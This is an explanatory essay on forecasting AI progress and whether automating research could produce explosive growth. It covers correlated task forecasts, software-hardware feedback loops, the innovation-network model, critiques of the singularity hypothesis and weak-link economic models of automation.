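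Patel's case would weaken if AI kept improving at mathematics while research agents stopped improving on questions whose answers can't be checked quickly. It would also weaken if new training methods kept raising scores in mathematics and coding but did little for jobs such as video editing. It would be weaker still if the mathematics system were task-specific, because developers would then have to build a separate system for AI research.

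### Combining the forecasts

A forecaster can start by listing the tasks and giving each a probability, but the combined forecast can depend on how finely the work is divided. If a forecaster gives a task an 80 per cent chance, then splits it into ten independent parts and gives each part 80 per cent, the combined chance falls to 11 per cent, although the work is the same. The parts of a single job usually share methods and data, so the forecaster should either give each part a higher probability or treat the parts as strongly correlated.

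The next step is to name the link between each pair of tasks. Ten tasks make 45 pairs, so it is easier to group tasks that share a model, a method or a source of data. Grouping also prevents a forecaster from counting the same evidence several times. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) groups similar predictions and estimates that AI progressed at 58 to 66 per cent of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. When it counts every prediction separately, the mean is 75 per cent and the median is 84 per cent.

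For a common-cause link, the forecaster can choose a correlation and use the formula above. Correlations between benchmark scores are a poor guide to its size, because they describe differences between models. A transfer link justifies a high correlation only when one model does both tasks. A tool link runs in one direction, so giving two conditional probabilities is clearer. For example, suppose a coding system has an 80 per cent chance of arriving by 2035, and a translation system has a 90 per cent chance if the coding system arrives by then and a 40 per cent chance if it doesn't. The translation system's overall chance is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 80 per cent. The chance of both is 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 per cent, compared with 64 per cent if they were independent.

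The forecaster should test how much the answer depends on the chosen links. For example, a forecast might give an 80 per cent chance to each of six tasks: proving theorems, coding, translation, reviewing contracts, folding laundry and packing boxes.

| Assumption | Chance of all six |
|---|---|
| All six are independent | 26% |
| Translation uses a separate system; the other three office tasks move together, as do the two robot tasks | 51% |
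| The four office tasks move together, as do the two robot tasks | 64% |
| All six move together | 80% |

If six tasks are independent, raising each one's chance of being done on time from 80 to 90 per cent roughly doubles the chance that all six are, from 26 to 53 per cent. If the tasks always succeed or fail together, the same change raises the joint chance only from 80 to 90 per cent. A forecaster who thinks the tasks are nearly independent therefore needs accurate probabilities for each of them, especially the ones most likely to be late.

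## When do linked improvements produce explosive growth?

Linked fields can speed one another up so much that growth explodes in all of them, even if each would slow down on its own. This happens when the spillovers between fields outweigh the diminishing returns within them. The most detailed model of the process implies that automating a fifth of computer hardware research could be enough to cause this. But that figure depends heavily on one estimate from the history of chips. The model also assumes that better software helps with every task AI does, which would not hold if every system did only one task.

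### One field on its own

Let S be the level of technology in one field, such as how much useful work a program gets out of a given computer. With a fixed research staff, suppose that

dS/dt = S^(1−β)

so that the growth rate of S is S^(−β). This is the earlier equation for technology with −β in place of ε, so growth explodes if β is below zero, stays constant if β is zero and slows down if β is above zero. If β is 0.5 and S starts at 1, growth begins at 100 per cent a year but falls to 50 per cent when S reaches 4, and to 10 per cent when S reaches 100.

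β also shows how much more research a field needs as it advances. To keep the same growth rate after S has doubled, the field needs 2^β times as much research as before. That is 15 per cent more if β is 0.2, twice as much if β is 1, and almost nine times as much if β is 3.1. Since β is above zero in most fields that economists have studied, a field with a fixed staff and no outside help normally slows down.

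### Two fields that help each other

Now let S be software and H be hardware, and suppose that progress in each raises the rate of progress in the other:

dS/dt = S^(1−β_S) × H^(φ_S)

dH/dt = H^(1−β_H) × S^(φ_H)

The spillover φ_S measures how much hardware helps software research. If it is 0.5, a fourfold improvement in hardware doubles the rate of progress in software.

Let g_S and g_H be the two growth rates. Software growth speeds up if the boost from hardware, φ_S g_H, is greater than the drag from software's own diminishing returns, β_S g_S. Hardware growth speeds up if φ_H g_S is greater than β_H g_H. If both inequalities hold, we can multiply them together and cancel the growth rates, which leaves

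β_S × β_H < φ_S × φ_H

The reverse is also true. If this condition holds, the two fields settle into a pattern in which both keep accelerating.

Suppose β is 0.5 for software and 0.4 for hardware, so neither would explode alone. They explode together if the product of the spillovers between them exceeds the product of their βs, which is 0.20. Spillovers of 0.5 in each direction are enough, because their product is 0.25. With spillovers of 0.3 in each direction, the product is only 0.09, and growth slows in both fields.

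An explosion in this sense can still be very slow. Suppose software initially grows at 50 per cent a year, and hardware growth keeps the ratio to software growth that the two would settle into. Both reach infinity in 36 years with spillovers of 0.5, and in under six years with spillovers of 0.8. With spillovers of 0.3, software growth instead falls to 28 per cent a year after ten years.

Because the condition multiplies the spillovers, help in one direction is not enough. A protein predictor might greatly speed up drug design, but the two don't form a loop unless drug design also speeds up protein prediction. A loop can also include more than two fields. If software helps chip design, chip design helps materials science, and materials science helps software, growth in the three fields can become explosive when the product of their spillovers is greater than the product of their βs.

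### Many weak links

The same reasoning extends to a large group of task-specific systems. As an illustration, take N identical narrow fields, each with diminishing returns β and each giving every other field a spillover of φ. Each field then receives N − 1 spillovers, and the whole group explodes if

(N − 1)φ > β

Suppose β is 0.5 and the spillover φ is 0.05. Doubling the technology in one field then speeds up progress in each of the others by only 3.5 per cent, which would be hard to detect in any pair. With ten such fields growth slows down, with eleven it is steady, and with twelve it is explosive. Two fields on their own would need a spillover above 0.5 for explosive growth, so a large number of weak links can have the same effect as one strong link.

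The illustration favors explosive growth because every field in it helps every other. If each field receives help from only five others, the total spillover is 0.25 however many fields there are, and the group's growth never becomes explosive. We expect many pairs of narrow systems to have no link. A better translation program, for example, does little for weather forecasting.

It also assumes that φ stays constant. In the earlier example of a project where coding takes 40 per cent of the time, making coding ten times faster makes the whole project 1.56 times faster, so φ is 0.19. A second tenfold improvement in coding speeds up the project by only another 6 per cent, so φ falls to about 0.03. A group of fields could therefore start to accelerate and then stop as the spillovers faded.

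### The innovation-network model

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues analyse a general network of this kind in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026). Research and automation in one sector raise the productivity of research in others, which creates a technological feedback loop. Higher output also pays for more research, forming an economic loop. Growth explodes if the two loops together overcome diminishing returns.

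In a simplified version with only software and hardware, AI performs a share f_S of the tasks in software research and f_H of those in hardware research. Better software and better chips both increase the amount of this work AI can do, so with a fixed budget the equations become

dS/dt = S^(1−β_S) × (SH)^(f_S)

dH/dt = H^(1−β_H) × (SH)^(f_H)

Software now helps its own progress, which reduces its diminishing returns from β_S to β_S − f_S. It also receives a spillover of f_S from hardware. The same is true of hardware, with f_H. Putting these values into the two-field condition and simplifying gives

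f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H > 1

Davidson and colleagues set β at about 1 for software, 0.2 for hardware and 3.1 for general research, which raises productivity in the rest of the economy. The table shows how much research AI would have to automate for growth to explode. The second column uses their values, and the third uses 0.5 for hardware instead of 0.2.

| What AI automates | Hardware β = 0.2 | Hardware β = 0.5 |
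|---|---|---|
| Hardware research only | 20% | 50% |
| Software and hardware research | 17% | 33% |
| The same share of every sector | 13% | 22% |
| Software research only | 100% is exactly on the boundary | 100% is exactly on the boundary |

For software and hardware together, the condition is f/1 + f/0.2 = 6f > 1, so the threshold is one-sixth. The third row adds the economic loop. If ordinary capital earns a third of income, a standard assumption, automating production and general research adds about 1.5 to the multiplier. The condition becomes 7.5f > 1, so the threshold falls to about 13 per cent.

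Hardware supplies 5 of the 7.5, so the low thresholds come mostly from that one number. By comparison, if β is exactly 1, fully automating software research only keeps growth steady. Growth would explode if diminishing returns were slightly weaker and fade if they were slightly stronger.

In a simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that fully automating software research and automating 5 per cent of other sectors produces a singularity within six years. In the simplified condition, software contributes 1, and hardware again accounts for most of the rest: automating 5 per cent of hardware research adds 0.25, while automating 5 per cent of the rest of the economy adds about 0.07. The simulation assumes this automation from the start, so the six years exclude the time needed to reach it from levels such as the 26 per cent Anthropic estimated for Claude.

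### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad argues that nobody has given good enough reasons to expect explosive growth. He criticises a model of Bostrom's in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad thinks a claim that strong needs equally strong evidence.

The main objection is that ideas get harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs; in the 2000s it led to less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent, but growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. Replacing human researchers with AI would not solve this, because the remaining discoveries would be just as hard.

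Thorstad's other main example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Between 1971 and 2014, research productivity in semiconductors fell by a factor of 18, and the industry kept up the pace only by spending far more on research. But diminishing returns alone don't determine whether growth is explosive, because chips improved much faster than research got harder. An eighteenfold increase in research is about 4.2 doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21.5 times over those 43 years. Dividing the first number by the second gives a β of 0.19, almost exactly the value that makes the hardware loop look explosive.

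A stronger objection to the hardware figure is that it is based on past progress and may not hold in the future. Thorstad points out that transistors are now only about ten times as wide as an atom, that packing them more densely causes overheating, and that new chip factories cost billions of dollars. If these limits raise β for hardware from 0.2 to 0.5, the threshold for hardware research alone rises from 20 to 50 per cent.

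Thorstad also argues that performance rises much more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains. Each of these is a single task, so the evidence is directly relevant to task-specific AI. However, the result depends partly on the scale used to measure performance. Chess ratings are logarithmic. Each additional 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds. Weather forecasts are not scored on a logarithmic scale, so this does not explain their linear gains.

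Chalmers supports his proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, with an average person, who designed nothing similar. Thorstad objects that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He also objects that the example concerns Turing's ability to design machines, and he thinks many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent but far worse at that. The second objection matters less for Chalmers's restated argument, which needs only a capacity that improves itself.

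*Rebooting the Singularity* (2025), co-written by Tom Davidson, replies to critics such as Thorstad by separating a weak singularity hypothesis from a strong one. It argues that the weak version is almost as worrying for AI safety and much easier to defend. It also assumes that running twice as many AI researchers is about as good as hiring twice as many people. In an online discussion of the paper, one critic objected that copies of an AI are identical, whereas each new hire brings different ideas and training. Davidson's co-author replied that companies hiring people run out of the most talented candidates. The critic accepted that a few copies of a talented engineer might be as useful as the same number of new hires, but said each further copy would add less because they would all share the same blind spots.

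### How fast do returns to software research diminish?

Researchers often report 1/β, known as the returns to research and written r. If r is 2, each doubling of cumulative research brings two doublings of the technology. Once AI does all the research in a field, progress accelerates if r is above 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* collects published estimates for software, including these:

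| Field | Central estimate of r | Range | Equivalent β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 1.20 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 0.79 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 0.53 |

The table includes chess because detailed histories of software progress are rare, as Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* explains. Chess is also the table's clearest example of a task-specific system, and its central estimate of r is below 1. A chess program does no research, so even a high r would not start a loop unless some other system improved the program.

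Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, explain why their estimates for vision and language models are unreliable. They measured research effort partly by counting papers in each field, but fields borrow from one another. For example, language models use "residual connections", a way of passing information around a network's layers that drew heavily on work in computer vision. They suspect that this makes their estimates of r too low, because outside research has probably grown more slowly than research at AI companies, so counting it would mean that less growth in effort produced the same progress.

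But borrowing can also make a field look more self-sufficient than it is. Suppose that software and its research staff both double in a year, which suggests a β of 1. If borrowed ideas helped as much as an extra 30 per cent of a doubling in staff, the field's own β is 1.3, and it would slow down sooner if the borrowing stopped. Estimates from general AI research may include spillovers that a world of separate systems would not share.

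A shortage of computing power for experiments could also prevent explosive growth. Ho and Whitfill estimate that this computing power accounts for about two-thirds of the research input at a leading AI company. If automation increases only the other third, they calculate that r falls to a third of its previous value. That would lower their estimate for language models from 1.89 to 0.63 and bring all their other estimates below 1. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) shows that the outcome depends on whether extra research labour can make up for the shortage. If it can do so easily, computing power need not prevent an explosion. If it cannot, software progress would become explosive only if β were below zero, in which case human researchers could have caused the explosion without AI.

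*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* separates two kinds of progress that a single β combines: AI taking over more research tasks, and AI doing more work per unit of computing power. Efficiency gains alone would leave people as the limit, while taking over more tasks without them would spread a fixed stock of computers more thinly. Explosive growth therefore requires returns above 1 for both. The central estimates are 3.45 for taking over tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, but the 95 per cent range for efficiency runs from 0.45 to 2.52. When the inputs were drawn at random from their plausible ranges, 49 per cent of the draws produced an explosion. The paper warns that this figure is not a probability, because the data are too poor to support one.

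Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, are more willing to conclude that diminishing returns would probably not prevent an explosion. They rely on Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r, which they give as 1.2 to 1.9. If r stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times faster within about 1.5 years of full automation. They call the evidence on computing power mixed. Davidson and Anton Korinek contributed to both this paper and the network model, so the paper is not an independent check on the model.

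In the network model, growth can be explosive even with a low r for software if AI also automates enough hardware research. Suppose r is only 0.4, the bottom of one published range, and AI does all software research. Software then contributes 0.4 of the required total of 1, and hardware has to contribute the other 0.6. If β is 0.2 for hardware, AI would have to automate 12 per cent of hardware research.

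### The odds for each feedback loop

Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) uses such estimates to give rough odds that progress would accelerate once AI had automated the work, leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles. It considers three loops: AI writes better software, AI designs better chips, and AI and robots build more chips. Davidson works at Forethought, and the note is based on mathematical work, unpublished at the time, by two other contributors to the network model.

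| Loops | Chance that progress accelerates |
|---|---|
| Software alone | about 50% |
| Chip technology alone | about 65% |
| Chip production alone | about 80% |
| Software and chip technology | about 75% |
| All three | about 90% |

For software, Forethought puts r at around 1, possibly slightly higher. For chip technology, it starts from an r of about 5, which matches the β of 0.2 in the network model. It then assumes that people's thinking makes up only 60 per cent of the inputs to hardware research, which reduces r to 3. The same adjustment would raise the network model's threshold for hardware research alone from 20 to 33 per cent. Forethought then roughly doubles its estimate because better chips also let developers train more capable models, but lowers it to about 4 because easy improvements will run out. It reduces the estimate further to account for physical limits.

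Chip production is rated the most likely to produce explosive growth because it needs no new ideas. If robots can build factories, chips and more robots, doubling the number of robots doubles the output of all three. Any improvement in the robots' design would then make growth accelerate, unless raw materials became much harder to obtain.

Forethought adds the loops' r values together, which matches the simplified condition above when every task is automated. Two loops with an r of 0.6 each would fade separately but accelerate together. If the loops were independent and one success were enough, the combined chance would be 82.5 per cent for the first two and 96.5 per cent for all three. Forethought's combined odds are lower because it expects the loops to succeed or fail together to some extent. For example, if more computing power doesn't make AI more intelligent, both chip loops become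 weaker.

### The time each round takes

These equations treat feedback as continuous, but real feedback comes in rounds, because developers have to train a model or manufacture a chip before they can use it to make the next one. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that this changes the form an explosion can take. Suppose A starts at 1 and grows at a rate of A² per year. If growth is continuous, A becomes infinite after one year. If each round takes a year and adds A² to A, the sequence is 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. This is much faster than exponential growth, but A is finite on every date.

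For A to become infinite, the rounds have to shorten quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. Solomonoff's series of 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on meets this condition. If no round could take less than three months, computing speed would double four times a year, a sixteenfold annual increase, and growth would be only exponential. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that rounds can become arbitrarily short, and concludes that such a loop would by default produce faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity.

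The length of a round is especially important when several systems form the loop. One round might require a coding system to improve a chip-design system, engineers to manufacture the new chips, and developers to use them to train the next coding system. The slowest steps determine how long the round takes. Chan and colleagues say that training runs can take three months or more, and that hardware improvements typically depend on years of manufacturing and construction. The low thresholds in the network model come mainly from hardware, which has the strongest returns but also the slowest loop.

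### When the software is many separate systems

The network model treats software as a single quantity, S. When S doubles, AI can do twice as much work on every task it has automated, whether in software, hardware or the rest of the economy. This is a reasonable simplification for a general-purpose model, though jaggedness and uneven transfer make it less accurate. Task-specific systems have no common level of ability, so doubling the ability of a program that finds bugs does not improve one that designs circuits.

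Suppose software research consists of ten equally important tasks, each done by its own system, and the ten systems together do the research that improves each of them. If all ten improve at the same rate, the condition for an explosion is the same as for one general system. But developers have to divide their research among the ten, so each improves at a tenth of the speed, and any explosion takes ten times as long.

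The collection is also more fragile. If β is 0.9, a fully automated field passes the threshold for explosive growth by only 0.1. If two of the ten systems then stop improving, the other eight contribute 0.8, less than the 0.9 needed, and growth starts to slow.

Shared methods would reduce both problems. If researchers found one training method that improved all ten systems, the collection would behave more like a single stock of software. Developers don't need a general-purpose model to share methods, although someone would still have to apply the method to each system.

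The hardware loop suits a world of narrow systems better, because faster chips help all of them. It would also require automating only some research tasks, and a separate system could handle each one. However, chip designers have used specialised software for decades, since well before AlphaChip, without causing explosive growth. One reason is that a task is automated in the model's sense only if AI's contribution grows in step with software and computing power, and a layout program that runs twice as fast does not do twice as much research. The estimate of 0.2 also comes from years when engineers were already using such programs, so it includes their benefits. To reach the 20 per cent threshold, a developer would have to automate that share of the work engineers still do.

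## What happens while some tasks still need people?

If even a few essential tasks need people, output has a finite limit, however good machines become at everything else. That limit rises as machines take over more of those tasks, so very fast automation can still bring very fast growth. Economists and their critics therefore disagree mainly about how soon machines will take over the remaining tasks, which depends partly on how general AI systems are.

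### Weak links

In 1986 a rubber seal called an O-ring failed and destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, although almost everything else on the shuttle worked. The economist Michael Kremer named a theory of production after the seal in 1993. An essential task that limits total output in this way is called a weak link. Aghion and colleagues applied the idea to AI in a 2019 chapter and found that tasks that still need people could hold back growth, but that growth could explode if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas.

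The usual formula combines the amounts of each task into total output Y:

Y = (a₁Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + a₂Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

Y₁ is the amount of task 1 done, a₁ is its weight, and the weights add up to 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is 1 or more, an unlimited amount of one task makes total output unlimited. If σ is below 1, output is zero when any task is left undone, and it stays finite when any task is limited.

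Spending on computers suggests that σ is below 1. If σ is 0.5 and the price of a task halves, people use about 41 per cent more of it relative to other tasks, so they spend about 29 per cent less on it. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that computers' share of income in US private business rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0 per cent, even though computing power grew enormously over the same period.

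Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, based on estimates of how easily machines can replace labour across the whole economy. These estimates average 0.3 in one review and range from 0.4 to 0.7 in two recent studies. Jones and Tonetti treat them as upper limits for σ, because an economy can also replace labour by automating more tasks.

### A tenfold or a hundredfold gain

If σ is 1/2, the exponents in the formula become −1, and output is the harmonic mean of the tasks:

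Y = 1 / (a₁/Y₁ + a₂/Y₂ + …)

Suppose an economy has ten equally important tasks with ten workers on each, and every task has an output of 1, so total output is also 1. Machines then become able to do nine of the tasks for free and in unlimited amounts, and those nine terms disappear from the formula. If the last task still has only its original ten workers, total output is 1/(0.1/1), or 10. If the other 90 workers all move to the last task, its output rises to 10 and total output is 1/(0.1/10), or 100.

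The tenfold gain is the limit Amdahl's formula gives when a tenth of a project's work can't be sped up. Moving the other workers to the last task multiplies the gain by another ten.

If workers stay on their current tasks, most of the gain comes long before the nine tasks become free. Output rises to 5.3 when machines make those tasks ten times more productive, and to 9.2 when they make them a hundred times more productive. Further improvement, however large, adds less than a tenth to total output.

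The gains also depend heavily on σ. The table shows how many times larger output becomes when nine of the ten tasks are free.

| σ | Workers stay put | Workers move to the last task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.75 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

How far workers move in practice probably varies. A bookkeeper can't quickly become an electrician, but moving between tasks within a job is easier. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of radiologists. There are more radiologists now, and they earn more, than in 2016, when the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training them. Jones's explanation is that radiologists do more than read scans, so automating part of the job can make the rest more valuable.

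### Freezing the list of automated tasks

Jones and Tonetti use the weak-link formula to estimate how much automation has contributed to US growth. In their model, a company switches a task from people to machines when the cost of using machines falls to the cost of using people, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes later, because machines improve faster than people do. Suppose a robot and a welder both cost $1 per weld, and the robot then becomes 3.6 per cent more productive each year while the welder does not improve. After 20 years, the robot's welds cost about 49 cents each.

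In this model, total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra machines and labour don't explain, grows at a rate of

baseline + machines' share of income × machines' lead over people

The lead is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people improve at theirs. For US private business since 1950, average growth is −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6, or about 1.2 per cent a year. Almost all of this growth therefore comes from the lead.

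To estimate the lead, Jones and Tonetti needed to know when businesses had automated each task. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list a hundred or more essential tasks in each sector, then to estimate what percentage of each task was automated at roughly ten-year intervals. By these estimates, machines did 33 per cent of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023, so the share left to people halved about every 40 years.

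Jones and Tonetti call this a "heroic measurement" and plan to repeat it many times to check its consistency. Some of the instructions also need correcting. The motor industry instructions tell ChatGPT to consider what fraction of farms had automated each task, which looks like a leftover from the agriculture instructions.

They then calculate what would have happened if the list of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950. Machines keep improving at their historical rates on the tasks already listed, but businesses can't use them for new ones. In this scenario, at least 87 per cent of the growth in total factor productivity between 1950 and 2023 disappears. As the machines get cheaper, their tasks make up a shrinking share of total costs. By 2023 machines' share of income is close to zero, compared with an actual share of 42 per cent, so further improvements to them have almost no effect.

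The 87 per cent figure is sensitive to the assumptions. It falls to 57 per cent if σ is 0.1 and rises to 134 per cent if σ is 0.5, which means productivity would have fallen under the freeze. If businesses automated tasks at only half the rate obtained from ChatGPT, machines' estimated lead drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and Jones and Tonetti give no figure for the lost growth in that case. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk they gave in February, puts automation's share of past growth at around half. The calculation also assumes that a freeze would not have affected how fast machines and people improved, though engineers would probably have changed what they worked on.

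Whatever the exact figure, a freeze is so damaging because improving many tasks raises output more than perfecting one. In the economy with ten equal tasks, making machines a hundred times better at one task raises output by 11 per cent, while making them ten times better at nine tasks raises it more than fivefold. Developers of task-specific AI would therefore gain far more by building systems for new tasks than by perfecting systems for tasks that machines already do well.

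Developers can keep building task-specific AI systems for further tasks, so the set of automated tasks need not stay fixed. Much past automation worked this way. Combine harvesters and spot-welding robots each do a narrow range of work, and machines like these helped to cut the share of tasks left to people from 67 to 19 per cent. Yet US income per person grew at about 2 per cent a year throughout that period. For task-specific AI to speed up growth, developers would probably have to automate further tasks considerably faster than engineers did in the past.

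### Unlimited software

Jones uses software to show how little an unlimited supply of one thing can be worth. Software accounts for about 2 per cent of US GDP. If AI made it free and unlimited, and nothing else changed, GDP would rise by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

where s is software's share of GDP. With s at 0.02 and σ at 1/2, the gain is about 2 per cent. With σ at 0.3, it is just under 1 per cent. If the people and equipment that now produce software moved to other work, the gains would be about 4 and 3 per cent.

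The same formula gives modest gains even for much larger shares. Jones and Tonetti assume that cognitive work accounts for a third of GDP. Making all of it unlimited would raise GDP by less than a fifth if σ is 0.3. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports a similar calculation from an essay by Jones, in which GDP rises by 19 per cent when AI replaces cognitive labour that makes up half of all inputs. That result implies a σ of 0.2, so weak links limit the gains more in the essay than in the March version of Jones and Tonetti's paper.

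The 2 per cent figure describes a single jump in output and leaves out software's effect on research, which could raise growth for years afterwards. Suppose programming makes up 40 per cent of research work and σ is 1/2. Unlimited software would make research 1.7 times as productive if other researchers carried on as before, and 2.8 times as productive if the programmers moved to other research tasks. If this raised economic growth from 2 to 2.5 per cent a year, output after 30 years would be about 16 per cent higher than otherwise, in addition to the original 2 per cent.

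Weak links also limit research. Benjamin Jones (2025), who co-wrote the 2019 chapter, argues that AI's effect on a research field depends on the share of its tasks that AI performs, how productive AI is at them, and how severe the bottlenecks are. Unlimited software might transform a field that mainly needs simulations but do little for one held up by clinical trials.

A task-specific programming system would fit the software example well because it would only write software. A general-purpose model that could write unlimited software would probably also do much other cognitive work, so software's share of GDP would understate even the model's immediate effect.

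### Two simulations of future growth

Jones and Tonetti include research through a feedback loop. Part of each year's output pays for research, which produces ideas that improve machines. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and pays for more research. Jones and Tonetti simulate this loop under two assumptions about how fast machines improve.

In the first simulation, machines keep improving relative to people at the rate seen across private business, 3.6 per cent a year. Growth in income per person rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075. Income in 2060 is 13 per cent higher than it would have been with constant growth.

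In the second scenario, machines across the whole economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry, which improved by 9.5 per cent a year relative to people. Economic growth starts at 4.2 per cent a year, passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

Jones and Tonetti label their March 2026 draft preliminary and warn that the numbers may change. Jones's slides from May already show slightly different numbers. In the slides, growth is about a tenth of a percentage point higher at each of the later dates marked in the first simulation, and it reaches 13 per cent by 2040 in the second.

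Each simulation has three possible endings: machines eventually do every task, people always keep 3 per cent of tasks, or people's share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. If past trends continue, growth looks the same in all three cases for about 75 years. After that, it explodes if machines can do everything, but falls towards 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which people improve, if people always keep 3 per cent of tasks. Several decades of growth figures would therefore not show whether tasks that need people will permanently limit growth.

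The speed of automation accounts for most of the difference between the two simulations. For the ending in which people's share shrinks towards zero, Jones and Tonetti give a rough measure of the strength of the feedback:

(0.5 + x/(1 − σ)) / 3

Here x is the percentage of people's remaining tasks that machines take over each year, 0.5 is people's own improvement, and 3 is the initial growth of total output, both in per cent a year. Growth eventually explodes if the result is above 1. With σ at 0.3, this requires x to exceed about 1.75 per cent. The historical rate is 1.7 per cent in private business, just below the threshold, and about 4 per cent in the computer industry. But a rate only slightly above the threshold would not bring an explosion soon.

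The first simulation fits the long record of steady growth. Electricity, engines, antibiotics and computers did not permanently raise US growth above 2 per cent a year. Weak links could explain this, but Jones also suggests that growth might have slowed without those inventions. In that case, AI might only keep growth at 2 per cent for a while longer. Jones also warns that weak links may delay AI's benefits without delaying its harms.

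### When automation is fast enough

Fast automation can overcome weak links because it leaves people with fewer tasks to do. Suppose the automated tasks are free, workers can move to any task that remains, and neither their number nor their skill changes. If people still do a share h of all tasks, output is proportional to

(1/h)^(1/(1−σ))

When σ is 1/2, output quadruples each time h halves. The table shows how fast output grows if h halves at a steady pace.

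| Time for people's share of tasks to halve | Annual growth, σ = 0.3 | Annual growth, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 years, as since 1950 | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| 10 years | 10% | 15% |
| 5 years | 22% | 32% |
| 2 years | 64% | 100% |

Growth can therefore be extremely fast while some tasks still need people. For growth to keep accelerating, each halving has to take less time than the one before. Davidson and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in their network model, where bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if AI takes over tasks fast enough. Their result doesn't show that automation will be that fast, and the record since 1950 gives little reason to expect it without a break from past trends.

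The table also assumes that workers move freely between tasks. If they stay on their original tasks and σ is 0.3, growth is only 3 per cent a year instead of 10 when people's share of tasks halves every ten years. Free movement is least realistic when automation is fastest, because workers have the least time to retrain. If machines took over half the remaining tasks every two years, many people could lose a second job soon after training for it.

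Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an adjustable model of AI and economic growth, includes two alternative assumptions about workers whose tasks are automated. By default, they move freely to whatever tasks remain. In the alternative, each worker can do only one task and stops working when AI takes it over. Epoch AI calls the alternative extremely conservative and says the default could give a relatively aggressive estimate of AI's economic effects.

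*GATE* also treats tasks as essential, with σ below 1. But Jones and Tonetti base the speed of automation on how fast machines improved in the past, while in *GATE* it depends on computing power, adjusted for improvements in software. Investment pays for more chips and for research on chips and software. Developers use some of the computing power to train larger AI models, which can do a larger share of tasks, and the rest to run the models as "digital workers". The extra output pays for more investment. If investment in AI rises sharply, automation can therefore speed up far beyond its historical rate.

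*GATE* leaves out shortages of training data and technical progress unrelated to AI, and it does not distinguish physical from cognitive tasks. But it can include a resource in fixed supply, such as land, which would still limit output after AI had automated all labour.

*GATE* is less suited to a world of task-specific systems, because it assumes that the most advanced AI models do every automated task. It orders tasks from simple to complex, and a large enough training run makes AI capable of all tasks up to a given complexity. With separate systems, a larger training run for translation would not help automate plumbing, so the same total computing power would probably automate fewer tasks.

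### Will AI learn the remaining tasks?

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) replies to an earlier version of Jones and Tonetti's paper, in which AI raised output by only 4 per cent by 2040. Coey regards the paper as a reasonable study of past growth but thinks nothing in its model is specific to AI. The model has one stock of ideas, which improves machines on every task, whereas in reality companies would have strong incentives to direct research at the bottlenecks.

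The economy with ten tasks shows how strong those incentives can be. Suppose machines have raised output to 100 on each of nine tasks, while people still produce 1 on the last task. Total output is then 9.2. Doubling output on all nine automated tasks raises the total by 4 per cent, while doubling output on the last task raises it by 85 per cent.

Developers of task-specific AI could respond to these incentives by building a system for the most costly bottleneck, without needing one system that could do everything. But a task can be hard to automate even when the reward is large. Jones points out that self-driving cars are still a work in progress more than 20 years after DARPA, a US military research agency, organised a race between driverless vehicles in 2005.

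Coey also questions whether past estimates of research productivity will still hold, because AI may help scientists find and combine earlier work or choose better experiments. Ideas would then still become harder to find, but more slowly than before. The model also can't represent AI improving AI, because it does not separate ideas about AI from other ideas. The network model of Davidson and colleagues does separate software research from other fields.

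Coey also suggests adding digital workers whose numbers grow with investment in AI. This would weaken the main limit on growth in Jones and Tonetti's model, the slow growth of human labour. *GATE* already has such workers. How much they help depends on what they can do, because a million copies of a system that only reviews contracts would not relieve a shortage of electricians. Coey notes that people and machines often work on a task together, whereas in Jones and Tonetti's model machines never make a person better at a task that people still do. AI that helps electricians find faults, for example, can ease a bottleneck without replacing them. Coey acknowledges that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model that includes them.

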